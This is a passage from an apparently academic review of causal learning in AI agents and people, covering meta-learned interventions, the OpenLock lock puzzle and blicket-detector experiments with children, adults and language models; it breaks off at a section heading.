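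In their formal argument, the expert begins every training episode by intervening on each variable in turn, and then takes the best action for some goal. The first phase is a fixed sequence, so an agent that has learned to imitate it can repeat it in an unfamiliar system. The agent then has all the information it needs to identify the causal graph, so it can in principle choose the best action. The argument assumes that intervening on each variable is enough to identify the graph. It also does not show that a real network that has imitated the second phase on familiar graphs will respond correctly to intervention results it has never seen.

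The researchers built graphs with five variables, A to E. The weights ranged from −2 to 2 and the noise differed between variables, unlike in the earlier task. A non-linear step also shrank each variable's negative values to a fifth of their size. In every episode, the agent had enough steps to intervene on each variable, setting it to 4 or −4, and then received a cue to make one variable as high as possible.

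In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E, and the goal was always to raise E. The network had a separate input and a separate action for each variable, so its design did not ensure that what it learned about A and E would apply to D and E.

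The agent earned close to the best possible reward on these graphs. Lampinen and colleagues also compared its actions with simpler rules, because a shortcut might have earned a good reward too. One rule repeated the intervention that had produced the highest value of E. Another repeated the intervention that had changed E most, reversing its sign if E had gone down. Two more used only correlations. The agent matched the expert's choices significantly more often than it matched any of these rules. In a fully linear version, the agent's advantage was smaller because the rules came closer to the expert, as one would expect, especially for the sign-reversing rule.

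The agent had also learned to depend on its experiments. Performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the intervention phase with passive observation in both training and testing, and it fell further without an information phase.

Variety in training also mattered. The main experiment allowed 1,277 arrangements of arrows, each with endless combinations of weights. With 428 arrangements, the agent still coped with the new link to some extent, but with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) similarly identifies the diversity of training data as one of the main factors in how well transformers, the type of network behind most language models, answer counterfactual questions.

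One test changed the generator itself. Agents trained on linear graphs earned more than 75% of the best possible reward on non-linear ones. This is a noticeable loss, but much of what they had learned still worked. They were in an easier situation than Montagna and colleagues' networks because they could gather new experimental results from the changed system.

In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which. The expert intervened only on those five. The agent learned to do the same, even with sets of five it had never seen together, so it had learned to follow the cue instead of memorising particular sequences. However, it did not have to discover which variables were relevant.

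Experimenting on one variable at a time assumes that each cause has an effect on its own. Jiang and Lucas (2022), in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, give the example of a child who uses a small lamp to find out which batteries are good. If one good battery is enough to light the lamp, the child should test them singly. If the lamp needs two, it stays dark in every single test, whether the battery is good or bad. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that where causes interact, an agent would have to intervene on combinations of variables. An agent trained only to make single interventions would have no experience with combinations.

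### What explanations add

The same study included a more complicated task, in which the agent saw an image of a room containing objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features was relevant, but the agent was not told which. The agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that feature, such as the only square if shape was relevant. It could first experiment by making an object unique in one feature and picking it up to see whether it earned a reward. In a final trial, a different object was unique in each feature, and the agent could no longer change the objects.

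Agents that had imitated an expert learned this routine and applied it to new combinations of features. They also handled a harder arrangement of objects than any in training. They relied on explanations to do this. During training, the network had to predict sentences describing each experiment's result, for example that shape was the relevant feature and that the object was the only square. Agents learned much less readily without this extra task.

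In another experiment, every rewarded object in training was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. At test, one object had the unique colour, another the unique shape and a third the unique texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape picked the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture picked the one with the unique texture. In effect, the designers specified part of the prior by hand when they chose which feature the explanations would describe.

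Lampinen and colleagues also gave a written version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two features. The model could solve episodes in which the third was relevant, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

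The model's performance also depended on the expert's routine in the examples. The model did well when the expert always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. It did drastically worse when the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer and texture was never the answer in the examples. Those examples included no tests of texture and never more than one failed test in a row, so they didn't demonstrate what to do after colour and shape had both failed.

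### Larger graphs and changed generators

In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to choose interventions on graphs with ten variables. Its reward depended on how much each intervention improved the graph estimated by AVICI, a separately trained network. After 50 observations and ten interventions, AVICI had about 76 correct entries in its table of possible links when the transformer chose the interventions, and about 72 when they were chosen at random.

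The researchers then changed the test conditions without retraining the policy. They varied the family of graphs, the strength of effects and the noise, and replaced interventions that fix a variable's value with ones that shift it. The policy still did better than random choice, although the gap was small in one of the noise tests. It also outperformed two hand-designed methods, which use an explicit probability model of the data, wherever the comparison was possible. But every test used AVICI to estimate the graph, and the policy had been trained to produce data that suited AVICI, so a different estimation method might have benefited less.

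The policy also worked on graphs with up to 30 variables, though its advantage over random choice shrank as the graphs grew. It could do this because its designers built the network to treat every variable the same way, regardless of position. Lampinen and colleagues' agent had to learn this symmetry from examples. Even with the symmetry built in, a policy trained on ten genes did no better than random choice on larger graphs in a simulator of gene activity where about 74% of the readings were missing.

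Networks that infer graphs from observations now train on far more varied collections of causal models. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 causal models, including random graphs of 10 to 100 variables, everyday scenarios in fields such as healthcare, and systems built around scientific equations. The table gives average F1 scores for four of the methods, which were given only observations. F1 combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links found, and a perfect score is 1.

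| Method | Random graphs | Everyday scenarios | Scientific equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained network) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GIES (hand-designed search) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CauScale (pretrained network) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Regression in random order (control) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

CauScale scored well above the control on random graphs but lost nearly all of its advantage on the other two kinds. FoundCause did better than the hand-designed search on all three. Pretraining can therefore produce a prior more useful than a designer's, or one useful mainly on familiar kinds of data. Li and colleagues warn that a high score may partly reflect overlap between a network's training data and the test. *DAG-FM* (2026) tried to avoid such overlap by testing its network on a family of graphs, a type of mechanism and noise distributions that were all absent from pretraining.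 The network did better than other pretrained methods in every case, which is evidence that broad training helps beyond the exact conditions it covers.

For language models, how a causal model is written can also change between training and test. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) describes a language model trained on questions about causal models written as programs. It improved on new causal models, and it did better on questions in ordinary language than a model trained on ordinary language from the start.

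Most of the agents in this section were scored on their rewards or actions and were not asked to state the causal graph. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored language models on both their answers and their graphs. It gave them random causal systems of three to seven variables, presented as properties of a crystal. The models could study past measurements and intervene on one crystal, then had to predict the frequency of another, and they had to write down the causal graph as they went. On six-variable systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting and with observations only, predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs had an F1 score of 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its graphs' F1 score rose to 0.80. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the causal structure, which is also a reason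 for caution about the earlier results.

These models also tended to stop experimenting too soon. On systems of four and five variables, they left about half of their permitted interventions unused, whether they succeeded or failed. In the failed runs, the final hypothesis often contradicted data the model had already collected. Requiring a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to check its hypothesis once against those data raised its accuracy from 48% to 60% on four-variable systems. Giving it a well-chosen series of interventions raised accuracy further, to 90%, but its graphs were less accurate than when it chose the experiments itself.

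## Lock puzzles: a built-in causal theory against learning from reward

The networks in the previous section learned from many examples what kinds of causal structure to expect. A designer can instead specify the possible structures and let the agent find out which one applies. Researchers have used OpenLock, a puzzle set in a virtual escape room, to compare such an agent with people and with agents that learn only from reward.

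### The OpenLock task

*Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task with 240 students as players. The room has a locked door and seven levers around a robot arm. Three or four of the levers are grey and work the lock. The rest are white and never move, but players have to discover this. Each attempt allows three moves before the room resets, so the player has to move two levers in the right order and then push the door. Every room has several solutions, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all.

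A hidden rule governs the lock. Suppose the grey levers are A, B and C. In a common-cause room, one lever unlocks the other two, and either of those unlocks the door. If A is the first lever, the solutions are A then B, and A then C. In a common-effect room, either of two levers unlocks a third, which unlocks the door. If B is the third, the solutions are A then B, and C then B. A player who has just opened the door with A then B can't tell which rule applies. But if all the earlier rooms were common-cause rooms, A then C is the obvious next attempt.

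Each new room keeps the rule but moves the grey levers. A player who knows the rule needs at most one attempt to find out what all the levers do, plus one for each solution. That makes at most three attempts in a room with three grey levers and two solutions, and four in a room with four grey levers and three solutions.

In the study, 160 students played six three-lever rooms and then one four-lever room, which followed either the same rule or the other one. They did better when the rule was familiar, both for common cause (p = 0.01) and for common effect (p < 0.001). *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that people averaged 20.7 attempts to find all three solutions without such training and 13.9 with it.

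People found four-lever common-effect rooms harder than common-cause ones, although a random pair of grey levers opens the door one time in four in both. This is probably because feedback comes later in common-effect rooms. In a common-cause room, a wrong first lever doesn't move, so the player knows at once. In a common-effect room, three of the four grey levers move when pushed first, so the player usually doesn't discover a mistake until the next push.

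### An agent with a theory of locks

In *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a hand-specified prior for this task. The prior represents each attempt as a causal chain with one link per move. Each link specifies the action, the object it acts on, how the action changes that object, and how the object depends on the one before it. For example, pushing the upper lever might unlock the left one. The prior also includes three basic schemas for how solutions fit together: a single chain, a common cause and a common effect. From these schemas, the agent lists every structure with the right number of solutions and every way of assigning the actual levers to positions in each structure.

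The agent learns about levers by counting how often each colour, position and type of action has coincided with a change in the room. These counts work like those in the Beta distributions for coins, but allow more than two outcomes. The agent keeps one set of counts across all rooms. When it enters a room, it copies them and scales the copy so that a few observations can change it. After several rooms, grey stands out in the counts but no position does, because grey levers have appeared in many places.

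The agent learns about schemas more slowly, once per room. When a room ends, it compares the structure of the solutions with each basic schema and shifts its belief towards the closest one, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one graph into the other.

To choose a move, the agent multiplies the two kinds of belief:

belief in a move ∝ P(it changes something | colour, position, action) × P(it belongs to a solution | schemas, solutions found so far)

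Suppose that A then B has opened the door, that the agent expects a common-cause schema, and that its counts make a grey lever nine times as likely to matter as a white one. The schema implies that A comes first again, followed by any of the five remaining levers. The counts then give C, which is grey, nine times the weight of each white lever. The agent needs the schema to know whether to pair C with A or with B, and it needs the counts to have a reason to prefer C.

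### Transfer results

The researchers ran 40 copies of the agent in each condition, with the same limit of 30 attempts per room as the students. The agent's results were broadly similar to theirs. In four-lever common-effect rooms, it did better after training on the same rule than on the other one (p = 0.004). In common-cause rooms, the training rule made no significant difference (p = 0.44), although it had for the students. An earlier version of the agent, in Edmonds, Qi and colleagues (2019), *Decomposing Human Causal Learning*, showed similar trends to people but needed more attempts.

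The supplement to *Theory-based Causal Transfer* reports tests of the agent with each kind of learning disabled. With only the lever counts, the agent still improved from room to room, but it performed worse overall and no longer benefited from training on the matching rule. With only the schemas, it improved slightly in common-cause rooms and had to try many arrangements of levers before finding one that worked. This version did better after common-cause training even in common-effect rooms, which the researchers had not expected. Much of the full agent's improvement therefore came from learning a simple fact about colour, and the schemas helped mainly in combination with that fact.

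The comparison agents used model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to earn more reward without learning a model of how the environment works. The table gives the average number of attempts they needed in four-lever rooms at the end of training, with a limit of 700. Agents labelled "after transfer" trained on three-lever rooms with the same rule before training on four-lever rooms. All four algorithms earned a reward only for solutions they had not already found in that room.

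| Algorithm | Common cause, from scratch | Common cause, after transfer | Common effect, from scratch | Common effect, after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 27.2 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 616.6 |
| TRPO | 6.6 | 644.6 | 36.2 | 483.3 |
| PPO | 8.8 | 85.2 | 121.1 | 700.0 |
| DQN | 696.5 | 699.9 | 697.6 | 693.4 |

DQN never learned the task. For the other three, earlier training was usually a severe handicap. The exception is A2C in common-cause rooms, but this is doubtful because another table in the supplement gives its result after transfer as 30.3. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that these algorithms did not form the abstraction that people and the theory-based agent used.

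### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison favoured the reinforcement learners by allowing them more attempts. They went through six three-lever rooms 200 times, with up to 700 attempts per visit, or up to 840,000 in all. The students and the theory-based agent had at most 180.

But repeating the same six rooms, and later the same five four-lever rooms, rewards memorising them. An agent that had memorised all three solutions to a room and picked one at random each time would take an average of 1 + 3/2 + 3 = 5.5 attempts to produce all three. TRPO trained from scratch took 6.6, which is close to this, so it could have scored this well without knowing the rule.

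The agents also had no memory of earlier attempts. Their input was 16 binary values describing the levers, the door and the lock, and these values were the same at the start of every attempt in a given room. So after A then B had worked, an agent could not use that success to choose A then C unless further training changed its weights. *Human Causal Transfer* had already pointed out that the best strategy requires memory and suggested recurrent networks as a next step.

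The agents also had little chance to learn a prior over structures, because each training run contained one rule and a handful of rooms. The researchers also tried MAML, a form of meta-learning that, like McCoy and Griffiths's, learns a network's starting weights. They trained it on both three-lever and four-lever rooms, but it still needed about 511 attempts in common-cause rooms and 402 in common-effect ones, and it too had few rooms to learn from. The agents of Dasgupta and colleagues, by contrast, had a recurrent memory and tens of thousands of possible graphs to learn from.

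Some of the harm from transfer also depended on the reward. With a small penalty for trying to move a lever that stays still, PPO took 7.1 attempts in common-cause rooms when trained from scratch and 7.3 after transfer, so the harm almost disappeared. It remained large in common-effect rooms, and TRPO did worse with the penalty than without it. These erratic results may reflect unstable training more than causal abstraction.

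The theory-based agent started with three basic schemas, which included both of the task's rules. The experiment is good evidence that an agent with a correct prior of this kind needs only a few rooms to learn the task. It doesn't show whether an agent with memory could learn the same prior from a wide variety of locks.

A hand-specified prior can also be wrong. This agent assumes that levers always behave the same way, so if a sequence of moves has no effect, it permanently rules out every chain that contains that sequence. If each lever jammed one time in ten, a correct pair would fail on 19% of tries, and a single failure would make the agent discard a real solution. *Decomposing Human Causal Learning* lists unreliable levers among the cases that future versions should handle.

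### Building in the graph and learning what goes in it

A designer can also require knowledge to take the form of a causal graph and let a network learn how to fill it in. Nair, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks*, tried this with light switches in a simulated house. Each environment had five or seven switches and the same number of lights, and the wiring differed between environments. The agent saw only small images from above, in which the glow of different lights overlapped. It had to work out the wiring and then reproduce the lighting shown in a goal image.

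A fixed routine first presses the switches one at a time. The network starts with a table that contains no links between switches and lights. After each press, it compares the images from before and after, and produces a list of changes to the links, Δe, and a set of attention weights, α, which determine which switches the changes apply to:

new table = old table + αᵀΔe

If pressing switch 3 turns on lights 1 and 4, a well-trained network puts nearly all its attention on switch 3, adds links from it to those two lights, and hardly changes the rest of the table. The network can therefore learn one skill, matching a press to its effects, and reuse it for any wiring. A second network receives the table, the current image and the goal image, and picks which switch to press. It has no memory, so it has to rely on the table.

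After training on 50 wirings with five switches, the agent reached its goal in 94% to 100% of trials on wirings it had not seen, depending on the type of wiring. The success rate was 94% for the type in which each switch controls one light but several switches may share a light. That type allows 5⁵ = 3,125 wirings, so 50 is a small sample.

This result depended on attention as well as the graph. When the second network read the whole table at once, instead of using attention to select the links relevant to the next step, its success rate on shared lights fell to 59%. Nair and colleagues also trained a recurrent network like that of Dasgupta and colleagues on the same structures as the graph-building agents, which makes this comparison fairer than the one in OpenLock. In most settings, the recurrent network did worse than the full graph-building agent but better than versions that built a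 graph without attention or in one step. The full agent benefited from a design that kept separate causes separate, much as architectural constraints later helped a network recover Newton's law of gravity.

The graph-building agent still had one advantage over the recurrent one, because its training included the correct wiring of every training house as a target, while the recurrent network learned only from an expert's actions. The exploration routine was hand-written, so neither agent had to decide what to test.

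### The wider dispute

Edmonds and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs mechanisms for learning explicit causal structure, because causal knowledge does not depend on any particular reward and can be used for many tasks. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), which uses OpenLock as an example, makes a broader case for giving machines this kind of common sense. Agents will meet settings that look different but work alike, and an object's effects can stay the same when its appearance changes.

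Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case for the other side in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually work best. In his view, researchers are drawn to building in human knowledge because it brings improvements sooner, but those who do so are working as if computing power were fixed. Sutton thinks the world is too complex for anyone to write down its contents, and would "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

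The theory-based agent has the weakness this argument implies, because it lists every possible arrangement of levers. Seven levers can fill a four-lever common-cause structure in 140 ways, but twenty levers can fill it in 19,380. Edmonds and colleagues acknowledge that these lists soon become unmanageable and propose sampling hypotheses instead.

Later results on video games partly support both positions. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several kinds of agent on unfamiliar games. One agent, EMPA, infers each game's rules by approximate Bayesian inference over all the rules that a hand-made game-description language can express. Other agents included DDQN, a deep reinforcement learner that trains on each game from scratch, and eight language models trained to reason step by step.

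| Player | Share of levels solved | Difference from people in time to first win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 0 |
| EMPA (built-in rule language) | 64% | 0.49 |
| Language models | 11% to 65% | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| DDQN (reward only) | 28% | 3.07 |

The last column measures how far each player's spread of learning times, on a logarithmic scale, is from people's. EMPA was far ahead of the agent that learned from reward alone, as Edmonds and colleagues would expect. But the best language model solved about as many levels as EMPA, and seven of the eight language models came closer than EMPA to people's learning times. They did not have the rule language, although their prompts described such games in general terms and gave hints about discovering rules. As in OpenLock, EMPA's built-in language fitted the test exactly, because the researchers had written the games in it. *Synthesizing world models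 for bilevel planning* (2025) describes this dependence on one language as a limitation of agents like EMPA. It proposes an agent that reuses symbolic concepts from earlier tasks and adapts them by writing short programs, so that the designer does not have to fix every concept in advance.

Yang and colleagues found that even strong language models, despite their broad training, had difficulty recovering random causal systems from interventions alone. Xiang and colleagues tested four models, all since superseded, on OpenLock using text descriptions of the room. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found every solution in an average of 9.1 attempts, less than half as many as people needed. When the prompt also included the three solutions from another room with the same rule, Gemini's average fell to 7.3. The changes for the other three models, including a slight worsening for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, were not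 statistically significant.

Students who had trained on earlier rooms found even their first solution sooner, after 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, but none of the models did. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack abstract causal knowledge they can apply from the start. Another explanation is that the students had played six rooms in which only grey levers moved, whereas the models had read a list of solutions from a room that might have used different colours. The students could therefore have known which levers to try without understanding the rule. The rule is also most useful after the first solution, which shows which levers fill which places. Gemini then needed an average of 1.1 attempts to find the second solution, down from 3.3, so it used the structure it had read about almost perfectly.

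## The blicket detector: expectations about kinds of causal rule

The lock-solving agent of Edmonds and colleagues started with a short list of ways a lock could work. Psychologists call a belief like this, about which kinds of causal rule are possible or likely, an overhypothesis. A learner can hold one before knowing any particular rule. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to turn on the light in a new apartment. Without an overhypothesis, this person might knock on the wall or shuffle on the carpet. Someone who expects wall switches to control lights will soon find the right one.

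### The machine and its rules

Much of the research on overhypotheses uses the blicket detector, a toy machine that lights up when the right objects, called "blickets", are on it. A learner can't tell by looking which objects are blickets.

*Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes an early experiment in which some children saw object A light the machine by itself, object B fail to do so, and then A and B light it together twice. Other children saw A light the machine alone three times, while B failed alone once and then lit it alone twice. In both cases, the machine lit up two of the three times B was on it, so a child who only counted how often B and the light occurred together would judge B the same. But the children said B was a blicket only in the second case, where it had lit the machine without A.

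Later experiments also varied the rule. Under an OR rule, also called disjunctive, any single blicket lights the machine. Under an AND rule, also called conjunctive, the machine lights up only when all the blickets are on it together. (Some studies require at least two blickets instead, which is the same thing if there are exactly two.)

With four objects there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of blickets, and either rule could apply to each set, which makes 32 hypotheses. Of these, 30 include at least one blicket. Suppose A and B are the blickets and the rule is OR. The machine then lights up when the learner puts A on it alone. Nine hypotheses survive this test: the eight OR hypotheses in which A is a blicket, and the AND hypothesis in which A is the only blicket.

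Under an AND rule, A alone does not activate the detector, and the learner's first success may come from A and B together. That result leaves 15 hypotheses, more than a success with A alone would leave. Twelve are OR hypotheses in which A, B or both are blickets, and three are AND hypotheses in which the only blickets are A, B or both.

Negative tests can make up for this. If the machine stays dark with everything except A on it, nine hypotheses survive, the same number as when A lit it alone under OR. A learner who knows the rule can identify the blickets in four tests, by trying each object alone if the rule is OR or by leaving out each object in turn if it is AND. The overhypothesis therefore determines which experiments are worth doing, as in the example of the child testing batteries in a lamp.

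### How children explore

In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues compared adults with four- and five-year-olds on machines of both kinds. The children readily accepted an AND rule when the evidence supported it, but the adults tended to stick with OR. According to Medical Xpress (2014), Alison Gopnik, one of the researchers, wrote that even the best students "acted as if the machine would always follow the common and obvious rule". *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) offers two possible reasons. People may become less open to new ideas as their knowledge grows, or young minds may be naturally more exploratory, which makes them somewhat less efficient.

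In these experiments the researchers chose the evidence, but Kosoy and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five explore a virtual machine themselves. Each child first watched demonstrations of two other machines. For about half of the children, the demonstrations showed that one machine followed an AND rule and the other an OR rule. For the rest, the demonstrations did not reveal the rules. All the children then received a third machine with three new objects, two of which were blickets, and heard that it could work like either of the earlier machines. Because the new objects had different colours and shapes, what the children knew about the old objects did not help them.

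Of the children who had seen both rules, 71% produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others (p = 0.002). They did not always draw the right conclusion from that evidence, and seeing both rules clearly improved their answers only when the new machine followed an OR rule. Children ran about 12 tests on average, whichever rule the machine followed.

An ideal explorer that considered only AND and OR rules would have needed about four tests. Some of the children's extra tests repeated a combination they had already tried, and about two thirds of the children put the same objects on the machine in a different order. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children were considering more kinds of rule than the experimenters had in mind, including rules in which order or chance matters. These tests were redundant on this machine but would be useful on the many machines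 that could follow such rules.

It is not obvious how to train an agent to explore like this. Kosoy and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for lighting the machine does best by putting every object on it at once. That works under both rules, so the agent never has to find out which one applies.

### Agents trained on the same task

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) therefore rewarded agents for identifying blickets. When an agent chose to stop exploring, it took a quiz, gaining a point for each object it judged correctly and losing one for each mistake. The task was easier than the children's in some ways, because the agents received symbols instead of images, could place several objects in one move and saw the result after every move.

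Training ended after 3 million steps (120,000 episodes of 25 steps each), or earlier if an agent earned the maximum reward in 500 consecutive episodes. Each child, by comparison, saw six demonstrations. When training covered all the possible cases, agents with a recurrent memory clearly did better than those without one.

The researchers then tested agents on cases held out of training. Some agents had trained only on AND rules or only on OR rules, and the test included both. Others had trained on two thirds of the cases within a rule type, and the test used the rest. None of the algorithms did well on the held-out cases, and Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the agents had mainly memorised patterns.

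In another test with held-out cases, agents trained on both rule types needed only a few steps to tell AND from OR, even though they could not identify the blickets. If any object lights the machine alone, the rule is OR, whichever object it is. But to identify an unfamiliar set of blickets, the network has to apply what it learned about some objects to others, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agent had to do with variables.

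Kosoy and colleagues caution that there were only a handful of possible hypotheses, so the agents may have had too little data to generalise from. Under an AND rule with two blickets among three objects, for example, the blickets can only be AB, AC or BC. If an agent trains only on AB and AC, A is always a blicket. The agent can learn to answer "yes" for A without testing it, and will then be wrong about BC. The coin predictor had the same problem when its training range excluded the true bias. The agents that learned to experiment on random graphs had hundreds or thousands of structures to learn from, so the blicket result may reflect a narrow training set more than a limit of reinforcement learning.

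Stopping exploration too early was a separate problem. The researchers also trained a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded episodes which actions lead to a chosen reward. Trained on records of random play, it averaged 0.16 out of 3 points. Half the time, a random player enters the quiz after a single step, so many of these records contained little evidence about the rule. When the researchers forced the random player to explore for 15 steps first, the average rose to 2.37. Ordinary imitation stayed near zero even with the longer records, because the same action can be right under one rule and wrong under another.

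### Language models and the OR rule

Language models get most of their expectations from text, where nobody has controlled how often each kind of rule appears. Early models generally did poorly on blicket tasks. In 2022, Kosoy and colleagues gave GPT-3 and PaLM written descriptions of the machines, along with all the evidence they needed. When the descriptions included an example of each rule, the models almost always chose the right rule for the new machine. But GPT-3 often named too many blickets, including objects that belonged to other machines.

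*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's LaMDA was weakest at causal reasoning. The paper suggests that learning a new causal structure may require exploration and constant revision, rather than "simply assuming the causal structures that are most frequently reported in language".

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found that language models reliably inferred OR rules but struggled with AND rules. The models explored by typing commands to put objects on the machine or take them off, then answered questions about the blickets and the rule. The gap between the two rules held across model families, sizes and styles of prompt, and results got worse as the task became more complex. An ideal explorer does equally well on both rules, so the task itself does not explain the gap. The models' inferences resembled those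 of adults more than those of children.

The researchers interpret the bias as a skewed prior and propose a way to flatten it without retraining. A program repeatedly asks the model for hypotheses, discards duplicates and gives the rest equal weight. For example, if 18 of 20 answers repeat the same three OR hypotheses and the other two are different AND hypotheses, the weight on OR falls from 90% to 60%. The model then has to choose tests that eliminate as many of the listed hypotheses as possible, and it updates the list as results come in.

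With eight objects, and therefore 512 possible hypotheses, models that started with more distinct hypotheses explored better and answered more questions correctly. With enough starting hypotheses, the models did as well on AND rules as on OR rules. The method still relies on the model to propose the right hypothesis at some point.

### Adults and models as experimenters

Adults might also do better if they could choose their own tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, with 306 adults and a machine with four objects. They called the blickets "nexioms" to make the task less recognisable. A third of the participants explored freely, half of them with an AND machine and half with an OR machine. Six language models did the same task, with 24 trials for each rule. The table shows how often each learner identified both the rule and the exact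 set of objects.

| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who explored | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

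Every learner did better on OR than on AND, but the size of the gap varied widely. GPT-5 did almost as well on AND as on OR, and did better than the average adult on both. DeepSeek Reasoner solved every OR case but only a third of the AND cases, so its difficulty was not with running experiments in general. The 24 trials are weaker evidence than 24 separate problems would be, because they repeat six pairs of blickets four times each, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Samiei and colleagues also compare the models with "top" human participants, but they selected this group for its perfect answers.

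The other adults did not control the evidence. Some watched the tests and results of a matched explorer. Of those who watched an AND machine, 45% identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the explorers. Another group proposed tests but received the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% identified the objects on an AND machine. The researchers conclude that learners benefit from seeing the results of the tests they chose, and that planning tests is not enough. Alternatively, the results of someone else's tests may have misled the last group, which would explain why it did so much worse than the people who only watched.

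The adults could therefore understand AND rules despite their preference for OR. Exploration gave them a chance to correct that preference, although they needed more tests for AND rules (9.6 on average) than for OR rules (6.4). Jiang and Lucas had already found that adults choose some tests to learn about the kind of rule, as well as about particular objects.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every plain AND and OR task, even without extra software around it. However, the researchers had told it in its instructions that the rule would be one of these two types. Like the children who had seen both kinds of machine, it started with the relevant overhypotheses and only had to choose between them.

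All of these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published blicket results for models released in 2026. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that small AND machines were already almost too easy for the strongest models.

### When the list of rules is incomplete

Alderete and colleagues therefore made the task harder by changing the rule partway through. The machine might start with an AND rule for A and B. After the agent had lit the machine three times, the rule changed without warning so that C alone lit it. To succeed, the agent had to keep testing a theory it had just confirmed, and then start again.

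Sonnet 4.5 on its own gave the right final answer in 96 of 110 such tasks. In 12 of its 14 failures, it answered immediately after the third success, before it could have seen any sign of the change. It was right in 79 of the 81 runs in which it saw at least one result under the new rule. It could usually revise its theory when it saw contradicting evidence, but it sometimes stopped looking for evidence too soon.

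The researchers also tested two additions to the model. The first was a written plan with stages for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. The second was a set of monitors, run by a smaller model, that checked for signs of an unexpected kind of rule and added a stage to the plan if they found any. With both additions, the agent solved 98 of 110 tasks, hardly more than the model alone. The additions helped more when the new rule was difficult, requiring C, D and E together. In one set of runs where agents had seen evidence of the change, accuracy was 80% for the model alone and 100% with both additions. In a larger comparison, the plan accounted for 94% of the improvement in accuracy, while the monitors mainly kept the agent from answering too early.

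The researchers wrote each monitor by hand for a particular kind of surprise, so together the monitors amount to a list of overhypotheses. The list included rules in which the order of the objects matters and rules that work only some of the time, but the additions did not reliably help with either. For a machine that worked 70% of the time, the agent also needed to repeat tests and judge the proportions, and naming the right kind of rule did not give it that skill.

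In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models' tendency to look for confirmation of their guesses. In the main task, a number game, a model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes three more numbers to learn whether they fit too. All eleven models favoured numbers that fit their current guess. Prompts that psychologists had developed for people, such as an instruction to try something opposite to the last example, raised the average share of rules discovered from 42% to 56%.

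One of these prompts also helped on blicket machines. With reasoning switched on, it raised the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 57% to 86%, though without reasoning the rate fell from 64% to 56%. The researchers then trained Qwen models on records of their own number games played with the prompt. The trained models did better on blicket machines without the prompt, though not as well as models that had the prompt but not the training. Facts about numbers don't help find blickets, so the models presumably carried over part of a strategy for testing guesses.

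Jhaveri and colleagues' measure of bias fits blicket machines less well than the number game. It counts a test as confirming if the model's current guess predicts that the machine will light up. Suppose that A and B together have lit the machine and the model guesses that either one is enough. Testing A alone counts as confirming, even though it will refute the guess if the true rule requires both. The researchers acknowledge the general problem, which arises when the true rule is narrower than the guess. Even so, models with less measured bias tended to solve more of the blicket tasks.

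### Error or reasonable expectation?

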